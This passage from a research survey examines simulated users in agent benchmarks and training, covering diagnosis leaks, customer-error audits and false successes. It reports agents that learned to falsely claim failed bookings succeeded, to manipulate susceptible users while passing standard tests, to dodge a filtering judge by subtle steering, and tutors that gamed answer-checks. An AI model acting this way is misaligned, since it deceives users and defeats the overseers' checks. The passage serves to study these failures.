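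On this scale, Yuki's request for a waiver would be critical_helped if it led the agent to the right result, and John Smith's premature hang-up would be critical_hindered. The first error would have counted as benign in the τ²-bench audit.

Nguyen and colleagues credit the review prompt to *τ-Knowledge*, "as implemented in τ²-Bench". The human audit in *τ-Knowledge* uses the older scale, with its single critical category, so the split seems to be part of the automatic reviewer in the shared software. That reviewer also has a version for spoken conversations, with an extra tag for interruptions. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) would need such a tag because it extends τ²-bench to agents that listen and speak at the same time.

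*SEATauBench* combines the two critical labels in its published figures, so readers can't separate helping errors from hindering ones. With Qwen3-235B playing the customer and GPT-5-mini as the agent, the main text reports critical customer errors in 21.0% of English conversations. In the fully translated versions, the rate ranges from 23.1% to 30.8%. The English counts in the appendix are 38 of 150 conversations in airline, 68 of 342 in retail and 78 of 342 in telecom, or 22.1% overall, which is slightly higher than the main text's figure.

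The judge also tags each error by type, and the tag closest to a leak is "revealed info early". Across the 492 English conversations in airline and retail, the judge applied it to the customer three times, always for a minor error. Invented details were far more common, with 95 critical instances. This suggests that customers seldom leaked information from their scripts, at least in a way the judge recognized.

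It doesn't show that helping errors were rare. An invented detail can help or hinder the agent. A made-up zip code can keep the agent from finding the account, while a made-up preference may happen to settle a question that the agent should have worked out from the policy. Only the judge's labels can show how often each happened. The judge had to mark every critical error as having helped or hindered the agent, so reporting separate counts would require no further review.

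Such counts would still depend on a difficult judgment, because a single transcript rarely shows whether a leak changed the outcome. An agent that had already found the waiver policy would have offered the waiver whether or not Yuki asked. Hindering errors can be easier to recognize, as when the customer hangs up before the agent can change the order.

### Difficult customers who abandon the script

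Other work makes simulated customers less cooperative, because real customers are often difficult. τ-Trait gives each simulated customer one of four traits: skepticism, confusion, impatience or incoherence. Agents tend to do worse with demanding customers. This may be because the agents aren't robust, or because the model playing, for example, a confused customer fails to make the request it was assigned.

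In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 872 τ-Trait conversations, 218 for each trait, and found a critical customer error in 244 of them (28.0%). The rate was lowest for confused customers, at 25.2%, and highest for skeptical ones, at 31.2%. The most common error was a missing demand, found in 156 conversations. A breach of the conversation format occurred in 94 and an ungrounded detail in 27, and some conversations had more than one of these errors.

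The audit used τ²-bench's definition of a critical error, so these errors, too, could cause a false failure. More than a quarter of the conversations may have been unfair to the agent, so a low score with difficult customers is hard to interpret.

The two audits may have differed, however, in which errors they counted as critical. Barres and colleagues considered format breaches typically benign, while in Xie and colleagues' audit they make up about a third of the critical labels. Without format breaches, the number of affected conversations would fall to between 156 and 183 (18% to 21%), depending on how many had both a missing demand and an ungrounded detail.

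### Why the rates cannot be ranked

AppWorld-UL, another test with a simulated user, has one of the lowest published rates: 4 wrong replies out of 312, or 1.3%. Next to τ-Trait's 28.0%, its simulator looks about twenty times as reliable. But the two numbers measure different things, as do most of the others:

| Audit | What the reviewers examined | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues, airline | 100 conversations | Errors that prevent success | 13% |
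| Barres and colleagues, retail | About 50 conversations | Errors that prevent success | 12% |
| Barres and colleagues, telecom | 50 conversations | Errors that prevent success | 6% |
| Shi and colleagues, banking | 194 conversations | Errors that can prevent success | 2.1% |
| Xie and colleagues, τ-Trait | 872 conversations | Errors that prevent success | 28.0% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, English | 834 conversations | Errors that helped or hindered | 22.1% |
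| AppWorld-UL | 312 replies | Wrong replies | 1.3% |
| Tajwar and colleagues, PAPRIKA | 200 successful attempts | Errors that helped | 1.5% |

The unit alone can account for a large gap. If each reply is wrong with probability *r*, independently of the others, a conversation with *m* replies contains at least one wrong reply with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*.

With *r* at 1.3%, this comes to about 12% for ten replies and 23% for twenty. A simulator with AppWorld-UL's error rate could therefore produce a figure like τ²-bench's or *SEATauBench*'s if the reviewers counted conversations instead of replies. Errors probably cluster, because a customer who has misunderstood the script may repeat the mistake in every message, which would lower the share of conversations with an error. Many wrong replies are also harmless, so only some of these conversations would have a critical error.

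The measured error rate also depends on which conversations are audited. Xie and colleagues' method searches for customer behavior that an agent handles badly, and they report a critical error rate of at most 2.5% for it, counting only failed attempts. Their 28.0% for τ-Trait covers all attempts, and they warn against comparing the two. An audit restricted to failures also can't find a false success, whatever definition it uses.

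Reviewers also differ, even when all are language models. For customer-service conversations, Xie and colleagues told theirs to treat a false alarm as far worse than a miss and to pass the customer whenever in doubt. The reviewer in *SEATauBench* checks every factual detail the customer gives and counts any that doesn't follow from the script as invented. These instructions would probably produce different error rates from the same transcripts. Xie and colleagues don't say whether people or a model did the reviewing for the τ-Trait audit.

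A blind human check gives their cautious approach some support. People reviewed 150 failed attempts that the automatic review had accepted and judged 148 to be valid tests of the agent. The check didn't measure how many fair attempts the automatic review threw out, or whether any of the successes were undeserved.

Two audits of the telecom domain reported very different error rates on much the same tasks. Barres and colleagues found critical errors in 6% of conversations, while the English counts in *SEATauBench* give 22.8%. Telecom had the lowest critical rate of the three domains in the first audit, but a higher rate than retail in the second. Between the two audits, the model playing the customer changed from GPT-4.1 to Qwen3-235B, the agent changed too, a language model replaced the human annotators, and the definition expanded to include errors that help. Running the *SEATauBench* reviewer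 on the original 50 telecom conversations would separate the effect of the new reviewer and definition from that of the new models.

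## Simulated patients: leaking a diagnosis, and withholding it from the simulator

In a simulated medical consultation, the agent plays a doctor who questions the patient, orders tests and names a disease. The hidden answer is the diagnosis, and nearly everything the patient says is relevant to it, whereas Yuki Nakamura's script in the banking task hid one step of a procedure.

*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds such consultations from a database of diseases and symptoms and a medical encyclopedia. A language model writes a patient case to fit a chosen disease. The model being tested plays the doctor, while GPT-5 plays both the patient and an examiner, who reports the result of any examination the doctor requests. In each turn, the doctor can ask a question, request an examination or commit to a diagnosis, and a consultation lasts at most 15 turns. The 15 models tested found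 the right disease in 48% to 73% of cases.

### Naming the disease and hinting at it

A leak is explicit if the patient or the examiner names the disease before the doctor does. In an implicit leak, the name never appears, but the wording, the amount of detail or the choice of findings points to the disease because whoever wrote the reply already knew the diagnosis.

One consultation in *ClinDEF* seems to contain an implicit leak. The hidden answer is neurofibromatosis, a genetic disorder in which tumors grow along the nerves. The patient opens by mentioning "café-au-lait spots", the medical term for flat, light-brown patches that are typical of the disease. The prompt for the opening line prohibits textbook terms and medical jargon, and most people would have said "brown patches". The doctor, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked neurofibromatosis first before asking any questions. It might have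 thought of the disease anyway, so the term may have saved it only a question or two.

A patient can also give away too much in plain language. *Patients With Personality* (Schlager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a doctor asks a simulated patient, "What brings you in today?" The patient reports chest pain that has lasted 3.3 hours, rates it 8 out of 10, says it spreads to the left arm, lists two chronic illnesses and the drugs for them, and adds that their father died of a heart attack at 62. A real patient could know all of this, though probably not the duration to a tenth of an hour. But the doctor hasn't asked for most of it. The paper's own simulator replies "My chest hurts!" and mentions the father's heart only when the doctor asks about the family.

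### Two disclosures in 200 cases

To check for leaks, Tang and colleagues had five clinicians independently review the same 200 randomly chosen cases. By majority vote, the clinicians found that two cases disclosed the diagnosis (1.0%, 95% Wilson interval 0.3% to 3.6%). They also judged 93.5% of the cases realistic and medically consistent.

The low rate is somewhat surprising, because the simulator has access to the answer, as PAPRIKA's does. Every prompt for the patient contains a description of the disease. Only the prompt for the opening complaint includes an instruction not to reveal the diagnosis. The prompt for later replies includes instructions to use everyday language, give no extra information and avoid copying the description word for word, but none against naming the disease.

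However, the reviewers were looking for a narrow kind of leak. Their instructions mention implicit disclosure but then allow any reasonable description of symptoms that doesn't name the disease, so the café-au-lait spots would pass. The majority rule also means that a leak only two of the five clinicians noticed doesn't count.

The instructions also exempt test reports that naturally contain a diagnosis, such as a pathology result. In another consultation, where the hidden answer is a dislocated lens, the doctor orders an eye examination and the examiner reports a displaced lens edge and "partial dislocation". The exemption is sensible, because a real examination would show this and the doctor had to choose the right examination. But GPT-5 wrote the report from a description of the disease, so the finding may be clearer than it would be in many real patients.

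The examiner's prompt creates another clue by requiring a "normal" result for any test unrelated to the disease. Real patients often have abnormal results unrelated to their complaint, but here an abnormal result should always point toward the answer. An agent trained on enough of these consultations could learn to rely on this pattern, which no reviewer could find in a single conversation.

Other audits of simulated patients check for different problems. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 consultations and judged whether the patient's replies agreed with the medical record, sounded like a real patient's and suited the assigned personality. A simulated patient that revealed the diagnosis in its record would pass the first check, because its reply would agree with the record.

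### Hindsight in simulated test results

Implicit leaks are hard to find by reading transcripts, because a single plausible symptom looks the same whether or not its author knew the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured such cues statistically in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* They used the records of 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, a US hospital database, and sorted the diagnoses into 50 categories.

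Their simulators produce laboratory results but don't converse. Tests built on real records need such a simulator because an agent may order a blood test that the real doctors never ordered. Four of the simulators, which Zhu and colleagues call gatekeepers, were general-purpose models instructed to hold the case file and report results on request. These were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters, and Microsoft's Phi-4. The other two, DiagGym and a smaller model that Zhu and colleagues trained themselves, had learned from real records to predict results.

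The measurement starts with a statistical classifier trained only on real laboratory results to guess the diagnosis. A simulator then generates results for a patient twice, once with the final diagnosis in its input and once without. If the classifier guesses more accurately from the first set, including the diagnosis has affected the generated results. Zhu and colleagues masked disease names in all the results so that the classifier couldn't take the diagnosis directly from the text.

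They compared five simulators this way, and the diagnosis improved the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The simulated results were also less informative than real ones. To express this, they calculated

(*p*_sim − *c*) / (*p*_real − *c*),

where *p*_sim and *p*_real are the average probabilities that the classifier gives the true diagnosis when it reads simulated and real results, and *c* is 1/50, the probability from guessing at random. A value of 1 means that the simulated results are as informative as real ones. When the simulators worked without seeing any earlier real results, the gatekeepers scored 0.16 to 0.32 and DiagGym 0.72. A more flexible classifier found more information in the gatekeepers' results, raising their scores to between 0.43 and 0.62, but DiagGym stayed ahead.

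These numbers don't show that it is safe to tell a simulator everything, because the explicit diagnosis added little information to the input. Both versions of the input included the patient's history from the discharge summary, which the hospital writes when the patient leaves. A text classifier identified the diagnosis from that history alone in 55.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for a classifier that read all the real examination results.

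A later, exploratory analysis did find an advantage for the agent. Zhu and colleagues selected 175 patients with conditions that blood and urine tests usually establish, such as kidney failure. An agent based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had the right diagnosis among its top five 8.0 percentage points more often when a fully informed gatekeeper supplied the test results than when the agent saw the patient's real results (95% interval 2.3 to 13.7). Its first choice was right only 1.7 points more often, a difference that could easily be chance.

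The gatekeeper's results contain less information overall, yet they help the agent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because the gatekeeper makes patients more typical. Some patients with a disease have a normal result where most have an abnormal one. The gatekeeper changed 61% of these unusual normal results to the expected abnormal ones when it had the full file and the diagnosis, and 39% when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. This would help an agent that looks for a few decisive values, but errors in the other values would hurt a classifier that reads 300 of them. If this explanation is right, this is environment hacking even though no one names the disease or says anything that sounds suspicious.

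The study covers only laboratory values and only open models that Zhu and colleagues could run themselves. An X-ray report is free text, so a simulator given the diagnosis has more room to include clues to it than in a laboratory value.

### Clues in the case description

The largest effect was in the text the agent reads before it requests anything. No simulator has replied at that point, so this isn't strictly a leak, but the same kind of text can supply a simulated patient's answers.

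Zhu and colleagues prepared several descriptions of the same 1,053 patients. One was the history from the discharge summary, whose author knew how the case had turned out. Another was a language model's summary of the patient's condition before arrival, written with instructions taken from DiagGym. A third reconstructed what the hospital knew on arrival, from the triage nurse's record and the patient's earlier illnesses, allergies and family history. Four models had to choose among the 50 categories from the text alone, and six agents could first request up to eight examinations, with real results. The table gives the share of correct first choices:

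| Description | Four models, text only | Four models, disease names deleted | Six agents with examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% | 43.2% |
| Summary by a language model | 39.7% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Reconstruction of what was known on arrival | 25.4% | 21.4% | 30.7% |

Deleting the disease names lowered every score by a few points but left the differences between the descriptions almost unchanged. The summary was 14.2 points easier than the reconstruction with the names and 14.8 points easier without them. Zhu and colleagues decided in advance what would count as a replication, then repeated the comparison, with names included, on 1,091 other patients. They found a gap of 11.1 points for the summary and 18.1 for the discharge history.

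The remaining clues are mostly symptoms and synonyms. "Melena" (black, tarry stools) points to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" points to a blocked bowel. In an invented example from Zhu and colleagues, the triage record of a 68-year-old woman lists weakness, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. A summary of the same hospital stay mentions two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen, which can cause stomach bleeding. The summary never mentions bleeding, so a filter for disease names would accept it.

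However, the doctor on duty might have learned about the stools and the ibuprofen by asking. MIMIC-IV lacks the notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so Zhu and colleagues can't separate what a good doctor would have found out from what an author included because they knew the answer. They therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, which could be much smaller.

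Replacing disease names with a placeholder can make the diagnosis easier to predict. When Zhu and colleagues did this in the summaries, a text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. When they deleted the names instead, it was 49.5%. The placeholders probably showed how often and where the disease's name had appeared, which varies by diagnosis.

*ClinDEF* generates its patients instead of using discharge summaries, but the model that writes each case is given the diagnosis and the disease's encyclopedia entry. The cases may therefore be more typical than real ones. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure this for generated patients.

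### Scores that depend on the patient

Easier case descriptions raised the agents' scores but hardly changed their ranking. Only two of the six agents swapped places between the summary and the reconstruction. Tang and colleagues also found that the ranking changed little when they used a different model to play the patient and examiner. The rankings of the 15 doctors with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.96 with one another, and the top four doctors stayed the same.

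Scores can change even when the order stays the same. *PULSE-CARE*, a 2026 audit of simulated-patient tests by Dutta, Mishra and colleagues, found that agents' scores change substantially when the patient simulator changes, according to Zhu and colleagues, who don't give the size of the change or say how much of it came from leaks. A more talkative patient could raise every doctor's score without naming a disease. A doctor who scores 70% in one simulated clinic therefore isn't necessarily better than one who scores 60% in another.

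### A patient who doesn't know the diagnosis

A patient can describe a stomach ache without knowing its cause, so a test of diagnosis, unlike the gloves game, can withhold the answer from the simulator that talks to the agent. *AgentClinic* (2024), an early simulated clinic, gives its patient simulator the symptoms but not the disease.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ClinVerse*, go further and split the patient into two simulators. The first talks to the doctor and has only what a patient could report: age, symptoms, medical history and a personality. The second holds the complete hospital record, including the diagnosis and test results, and never talks to the doctor. When the doctor orders a test, it passes the findings to a simulated laboratory. Before a reply reaches the doctor, a self-check compares it with what the patient may know and with the evidence in the case, and revises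 or rejects it if it reveals privileged information, lacks support or comes too early.

To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues asked six forbidden questions in each of 100 cases. The questions requested the diagnosis, test results or the complete medical record. They tried all four combinations of one or two simulators, with and without the self-check, which gave 600 replies for each:

| Setup | Replies with a suspected disclosure | Disclosures when asked about tests | Refusals |
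|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, no self-check | 47.2% | 87.0% | 10.0% |
| Two simulators, no self-check | 36.8% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| One simulator with self-check | 25.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Two simulators with self-check | 5.7% | 13.5% | 84.7% |

Withholding the record helped modestly on its own, and the self-check helped more. If the two measures had worked independently, about 20% of replies would still have contained disclosures when both were used, but only 5.7% did.

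In the second row, the simulated patient has no access to the unrevealed test results, yet it appeared to disclose some in 66% of its replies to questions about tests. Chen and colleagues used an automatic word search to find disclosures, and their definition includes any objective finding the case doesn't support. Many of these replies are therefore probably inventions, such as a potassium level the model makes up when asked for one.

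Such inventions are wrong observations rather than leaks, and they may explain why the two measures work so well together. If the simulator has no test results, a check can treat any number it reports as unsupported, whereas a number leaked from the whole record matches the evidence and is harder to reject.

The percentages come from tests in which someone was trying to extract secrets from the patient. In 98 ordinary consultations, with 393 questions to the patient in total, Chen and colleagues found only two cases in which the doctor explicitly asked for an unavailable diagnosis or test result. They also found few unnecessary refusals in these consultations, but they didn't report how often the patient leaked something unprompted.

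### What withholding leaves in place

The word search can't find implicit leaks, and the split doesn't remove their source. Chen and colleagues take many of the patient's facts from hospital records, including narratives in discharge summaries. They delete text that reveals the diagnosis, and from radiology reports they keep only the findings, but Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that many clues would survive. The talking simulator may also infer the disease. A capable model told about tarry stools and daily ibuprofen can guess that the patient is bleeding, and may then answer the next question like a textbook case of bleeding.

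Some real patients already know their diagnosis. Someone with long-standing heart failure can tell the doctor about it, so hiding it would make the consultation less realistic. In the MIMIC-IV study, 32% of the reconstructions of what was known on arrival contained a diagnosis term, partly because of such chronic conditions.

Oversharing is another problem the split can't solve, because the patient legitimately knows every symptom. In *ClinVerse*, the doctor's score includes the share of the patient's information that comes out during the consultation, with key facts counting three times as much as background details. A patient who volunteered everything at the first question would therefore give a poor interviewer full marks on this measure. The self-check is supposed to stop premature disclosures, but the stress test included only requests for forbidden information, so it doesn't show how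 well the self-check does this.

The diagnosis also remains available elsewhere in the environment. When the doctor orders a test that the hospital never performed, a small model called ClinLab predicts the result. ClinLab's training data included the rest of the patient's record, including the diagnoses. Its predictions could therefore make patients more typical, as the gatekeepers' results seemed to do.

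When Chen and colleagues replaced 20% of the real test values with ClinLab's predictions, the doctor's accuracy at identifying the broad disease category rose from 26.0% to 28.3%. A leak would produce a rise like this, but it is about as large as the ordinary variation between runs.

In a separate comparison, the doctor agent found the right category in 39.2% of cases when the laboratory returned nothing for unrecorded tests, and in 35.6% when ClinLab filled the gaps with predictions. Chen and colleagues suspect that without the predictions, agents use the missing results as clues. For example, if a hospital never ordered a heart scan, its doctors probably didn't suspect a heart problem.

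## Training an agent against a simulated user: when errors are rewarded

A simulator's error distorts the score in a test, but in training it also makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it wrote just before the error. For example, the city-guessing agent in *ArCHer* learned phrasings that got the simulator to reveal the city's name. The size of this effect depends on how the training method selects its examples and on whether anything besides the simulator's judgment determines success.

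### Which success PAPRIKA copies

In PAPRIKA, Tajwar and colleagues usually sample 20 attempts at a task and pair the shortest success with a randomly chosen worse attempt, which either failed or took many more turns. Training makes the agent's messages in the better attempt more probable relative to those in the worse one.

Suppose that all 20 attempts at a task succeed, and that each independently has a 1.5% chance of being false, the rate in the PAPRIKA audit. The chance that at least one of them is false is

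1 − 0.985^20 ≈ 0.26.

In about 26% of such tasks, the procedure would have a false success to choose from. Whether it chose that one would depend on the attempt's length. If a leak always made an attempt the shortest of the 20, the preferred example would be false in all of those tasks. If false successes were as long as honest ones, the preferred example would be false only 1.5% of the time, the same rate as among all successes. If leaks came only in attempts that had already run longer than the honest ones, it would almost never be false.

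The Camagüey leak came after what the agent called its 12th question, so an honest win in ten turns would have ranked above it. If the simulator mistakes a description for a guess on the third question, the error does more damage, because few honest attempts are that short. These examples are only illustrative, since the audit didn't check which false successes became preferred examples. The errors also may not be independent. With the simulator at temperature 0, a topic that causes one error will probably cause more, which would concentrate the false successes in fewer tasks.

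Hard tasks are more vulnerable to false successes than this calculation suggests. If only one attempt in 20 succeeds, the procedure favors that attempt regardless of its length, and when a task is beyond the agent's ability, the only successes may be false ones.

Tajwar and colleagues also train the agent to imitate successes directly. For each task, they keep successes that differ in their number of turns, about five per task in twenty questions and guess my city. A late leak doesn't make a success less likely to be kept. The Camagüey game could stay in the data alongside a ten-turn win, and would certainly stay if no other success on that city had the same length.

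Both kinds of training apply only to the agent's messages, so the agent doesn't learn to imitate the simulator's mistake. From the Camagüey game, it would learn to announce a final question early and, once it has the name, to put that name in its farewell. Training would reinforce the announcement whether or not the announcement had caused the leak.

PAPRIKA's main dataset comes from the untrained model, which limits the damage, because the agent never gets to refine a trick that worked. In reinforcement learning, each new version of the agent produces the attempts that train the next one. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores an attempt by comparing its reward *R* with the other attempts at the same task:

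*A* = (*R* − mean) / standard deviation.

A positive *A* makes the attempt's messages more probable. Suppose there are eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If seven succeed, each success lies 1/8 above the mean. If only one succeeds, it lies 7/8 above the mean. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so the lone success is reinforced seven times as strongly. This is appropriate if the agent earned the success, but not if the simulator gave away the answer.

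### Approval as the only target

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained agents that were rewarded only for a simulated user's approval. The settings were therapy-style conversations, ticket and hotel bookings, advice on a risky choice, and political questions. The agent was Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct model. The same model usually played the user and rated the agent's replies from 1 to 10, but GPT-4o-mini did the rating in the advice setting.

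The training method was a repeated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from good and bad examples that don't need to be paired. In each round, the agent held a batch of conversations. The highest-rated sixteenth represented conversations that a user had given a thumbs-up, and the lowest-rated sixteenth represented those given a thumbs-down. The agent was trained on both groups before it held the next batch.

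Within a few rounds, agents that had at first behaved almost entirely acceptably were encouraging harmful habits, leaving out the risks of a bad decision and agreeing with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

The booking setting is the closest to a false success in a task environment. The agent calls a booking tool, the tool returns an error, and the simulated user sees neither the call nor the error. Users tended to give low ratings when the agent mentioned the error, and the agent learned to say that the booking had gone through, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as though it had not tried to book yet. Limiting what a simulated user knows can prevent leaks, since a patient who doesn't know the diagnosis can't reveal it, but it also prevents a customer who can't see the booking system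 from catching a lie about it.

Few real users would approve of harmful advice, so Williams and colleagues also mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Susceptible users, whose notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the agent learned to manipulate them and behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this agent and the untrained one.

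The agent could tell the users apart even without the word "gullible" in their notes. In one variation, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, and the agent learned to treat users who liked red as susceptible. In another, the opening information was identical, so the agent had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

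The researchers built in the weakness by writing prompts that made some simulated users reward bad advice and by using a booking tool that failed every time. The experiment therefore can't show how often real people would reward manipulation, but it does show that agents learn through training to win such approval where it exists, even when it is rare. In the therapy setting, the fault lay in using the users' approval as the goal. The simulator made no mistake, because the susceptible users were following their instructions.

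### Judges that filter the training conversations

The natural remedy is to have another model remove the bad conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The first used a general prompt about harmful behavior, and the second used a longer list of principles. In the third, the judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and conversations scoring above 2 were discarded. The fourth used the general prompt but kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

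Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best, and using the harm score and the negative examples together didn't combine their benefits. Filtering still did better than the other remedy tested, mixing ordinary safety data into the training. That remedy had little effect in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the agent from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded. The agent instead learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the destination's weather. This behavior is harder to recognize, since a good travel agent might also mention the weather.

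Selection probably explains the judge's failure. An honest report of the error passed the filter but earned a low rating, while the filter removed lies, which earned high ratings. Steering the user away could both pass the filter and earn a high rating, so it remained among the top-rated conversations. Lack of information doesn't explain the failure. PAPRIKA's judge saw only the agent's latest message, but this one saw the tool calls and the errors, and its instructions stated that the user could not see them and that hiding an error was deceptive.

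In the therapy and political settings, the filter failed in a different way. It removed most of the openly harmful conversations, leaving borderline ones that the judge classed as harmless. The agent trained on these still learned to behave harmfully, apparently because small steps in one direction, each acceptable to the judge, added up over many rounds.

GPT-4o-mini also graded most of the behavior after training, so any harm it couldn't detect would pass the filter and also go uncounted in the results. The remaining harm could be greater than the published figures. But GPT-4o-mini is an inexpensive model from 2024, and a current judge would probably detect more of the steering.

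A more recent result looks much better for judges. *OdysSim* (2026) trains models to imitate human behavior, so the trained model is itself a simulator, and a judge supplies much of its reward. Some of its outputs were aimed at pleasing the judge. When the researchers added a language model to detect and penalize such outputs, the detected rate fell from roughly 20–25% to nearly zero. However, if the same detector both imposed the penalty and supplied the count, the behavior may have stopped or may have taken a form the detector doesn't recognize, as happened with the bookings. Telling which happened would require having people or an unrelated model read the outputs.

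Replacing the user's approval with a judge's doesn't always improve training either. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained on a reward taken directly from the simulated user outperformed those rewarded by an external judge, and their training took far less computing. Each test task had a checklist of 10 to 12 objective requirements, so the result measures more than the simulated user's satisfaction. However, a checklist for a written response doesn't show whether an assistant would lie about an action the user can't see, such as a failed booking.

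### A tutor with a checkable answer

A simulated user's approval is an opinion, so a model has to supply it. Many tasks also have a result that a program can check, such as a number or the contents of a database, but the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a trend away from such checks. As simulated users become vaguer, more emotional and more individual, designers add reward models to a simple task-success signal to capture the new behavior.

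In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics tutor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on conversations with a simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and the tutor's basic reward was the share of correct answers. Here the agent can give the answer to the simulator, the reverse of a guessing game. Under the rules, the tutor should guide the student and not present the solution, so a correct answer that the student merely copied is a false success, which checking the answer doesn't prevent.

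To discourage this, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had another model judge whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether it had been helpful. If the judge rejected the conversation on either ground, they subtracted a penalty *λ* from the reward. A model from a different family, Gemma3-27B, then counted the giveaways on 500 new problems:

| Tutor | Conversations in which it gave away the solution | Rise in the student's solve rate, in percentage points |
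|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| *λ* = 0 | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| *λ* = 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
| *λ* = 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
| *λ* = 1.0 | 18.4% | 24.7 |
| *λ* = 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 |
| *λ* = 1.5 | 5.4% | 21.2 |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate of giveaways. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern, but here the simulated student had no opinion to manipulate and a program checked every answer. The penalty greatly reduced giveaways, although the rate rose between penalties of 0.75 and 1.0, probably because of chance differences between training runs.

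The reward rule shows how much depends on the judge. Let *s*_tell and *s*_teach be the student's success rates after a tutor tells the answer and after it teaches properly, and let *d* be the chance that the judge notices the telling. If the judge never rejects good teaching, telling pays whenever

*s*_tell − *s*_teach > *dλ*.

The left side can't exceed 1, so a penalty of 1.5 would make telling unprofitable even if the judge missed a third of the cases, as long as the misses were random. But they may not be random. If the judge consistently misses certain wordings, *d* is close to zero for them, and no penalty will discourage the tutor from using them. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw tutors with low penalties hand over fragments of the answer, for example by leaving the student only "2+3=?" to complete.

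A later measurement makes the penalty look less successful. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) tested the earlier tutor with a much stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the tutor gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it was trained from. The original study had reported 29.3% for that untrained model. The change of judge may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also used different problems and allowed conversations of different lengths. But the follow-up also checked whether the tutor had left the student only trivial work, which would cover the fragments, and a tutor trained to satisfy a lenient judge could easily fail that test.

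### When telling earns nothing

Macina and colleagues also tried to remove the incentive itself. After the conversation, their simulated student works on a new problem that needs the same method. It can still see its own messages, but placeholders replace the tutor's. A tutor gains nothing directly by stating the answer, because the answer is to a different problem and the tutor's message is hidden.

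The reward is the student's improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. If the student solved 40% of attempts before the conversation and 55% after it, the reward is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25. A judge also makes two yes-or-no checks on each conversation, one for factual mistakes and one for giving away the solution. Failing either check means a fixed penalty.

To see what each part contributed, Macina and colleagues trained versions of a small tutor with one part missing and tested them on 494 problems. The tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations without the two checks and in 31% with them. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 without the checks and 0.25 with them. The researchers conclude that training does not remove a behavior that carries no penalty.

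An agent will learn to tell if telling raises its reward, but removing that incentive isn't enough to stop it, because language models already tend to answer questions and training won't change that habit unless it lowers the reward. The same may be true of an agent that habitually asks a simulator to reveal the answer, if the request rarely works but never lowers the reward.

The evidence for the checks comes from only one training run per version and one model size. The untrained small model is not a useful baseline, because 70% of its messages reached the student empty and so could not give anything away. Training with the full method left the giveaway rate at 9% in the largest tutor, which has 27 billion parameters, but reduced it from 98% to 32% in a 14-billion-parameter tutor.

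### Learning one simulator's habits

A database check would have caught the lie about the booking, since no booking existed. Zeng and colleagues trained customer-service agents with such a check in *LOGIGEN*, but still found signs that an agent had adapted to its simulated user.

A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained as an agent twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. The user's temperature was 0.1 in one run, which made its replies predictable, and 1.0 in the other, which made them more varied. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and improved faster. Its score on τ²-bench's retail tasks stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, but when GPT-4.1 did, the score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the varied user kept its performance with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

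Zeng and colleagues interpret this as exploitation of the simulator, perhaps through phrasings that drew extra hints. The scores would also fit if the agent had grown used to one way of talking and coped badly with another. Either would hurt the agent with real customers, but only the extra hints would make its training successes false. Counting the hints in conversations from before and after the peak would help distinguish the two explanations, but the study reports only scores.

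The result also raises a concern about PAPRIKA's use of temperature 0 for its simulator. A predictable simulator is reasonable for comparing agents, but an agent trained against it repeatedly can adapt to its fixed behavior. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several different models as users, along with varied personalities and interruptions. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* proposes training the simulator as well, so that it behaves more like real users.

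## Memphis: a simulated city in which every trial was audited

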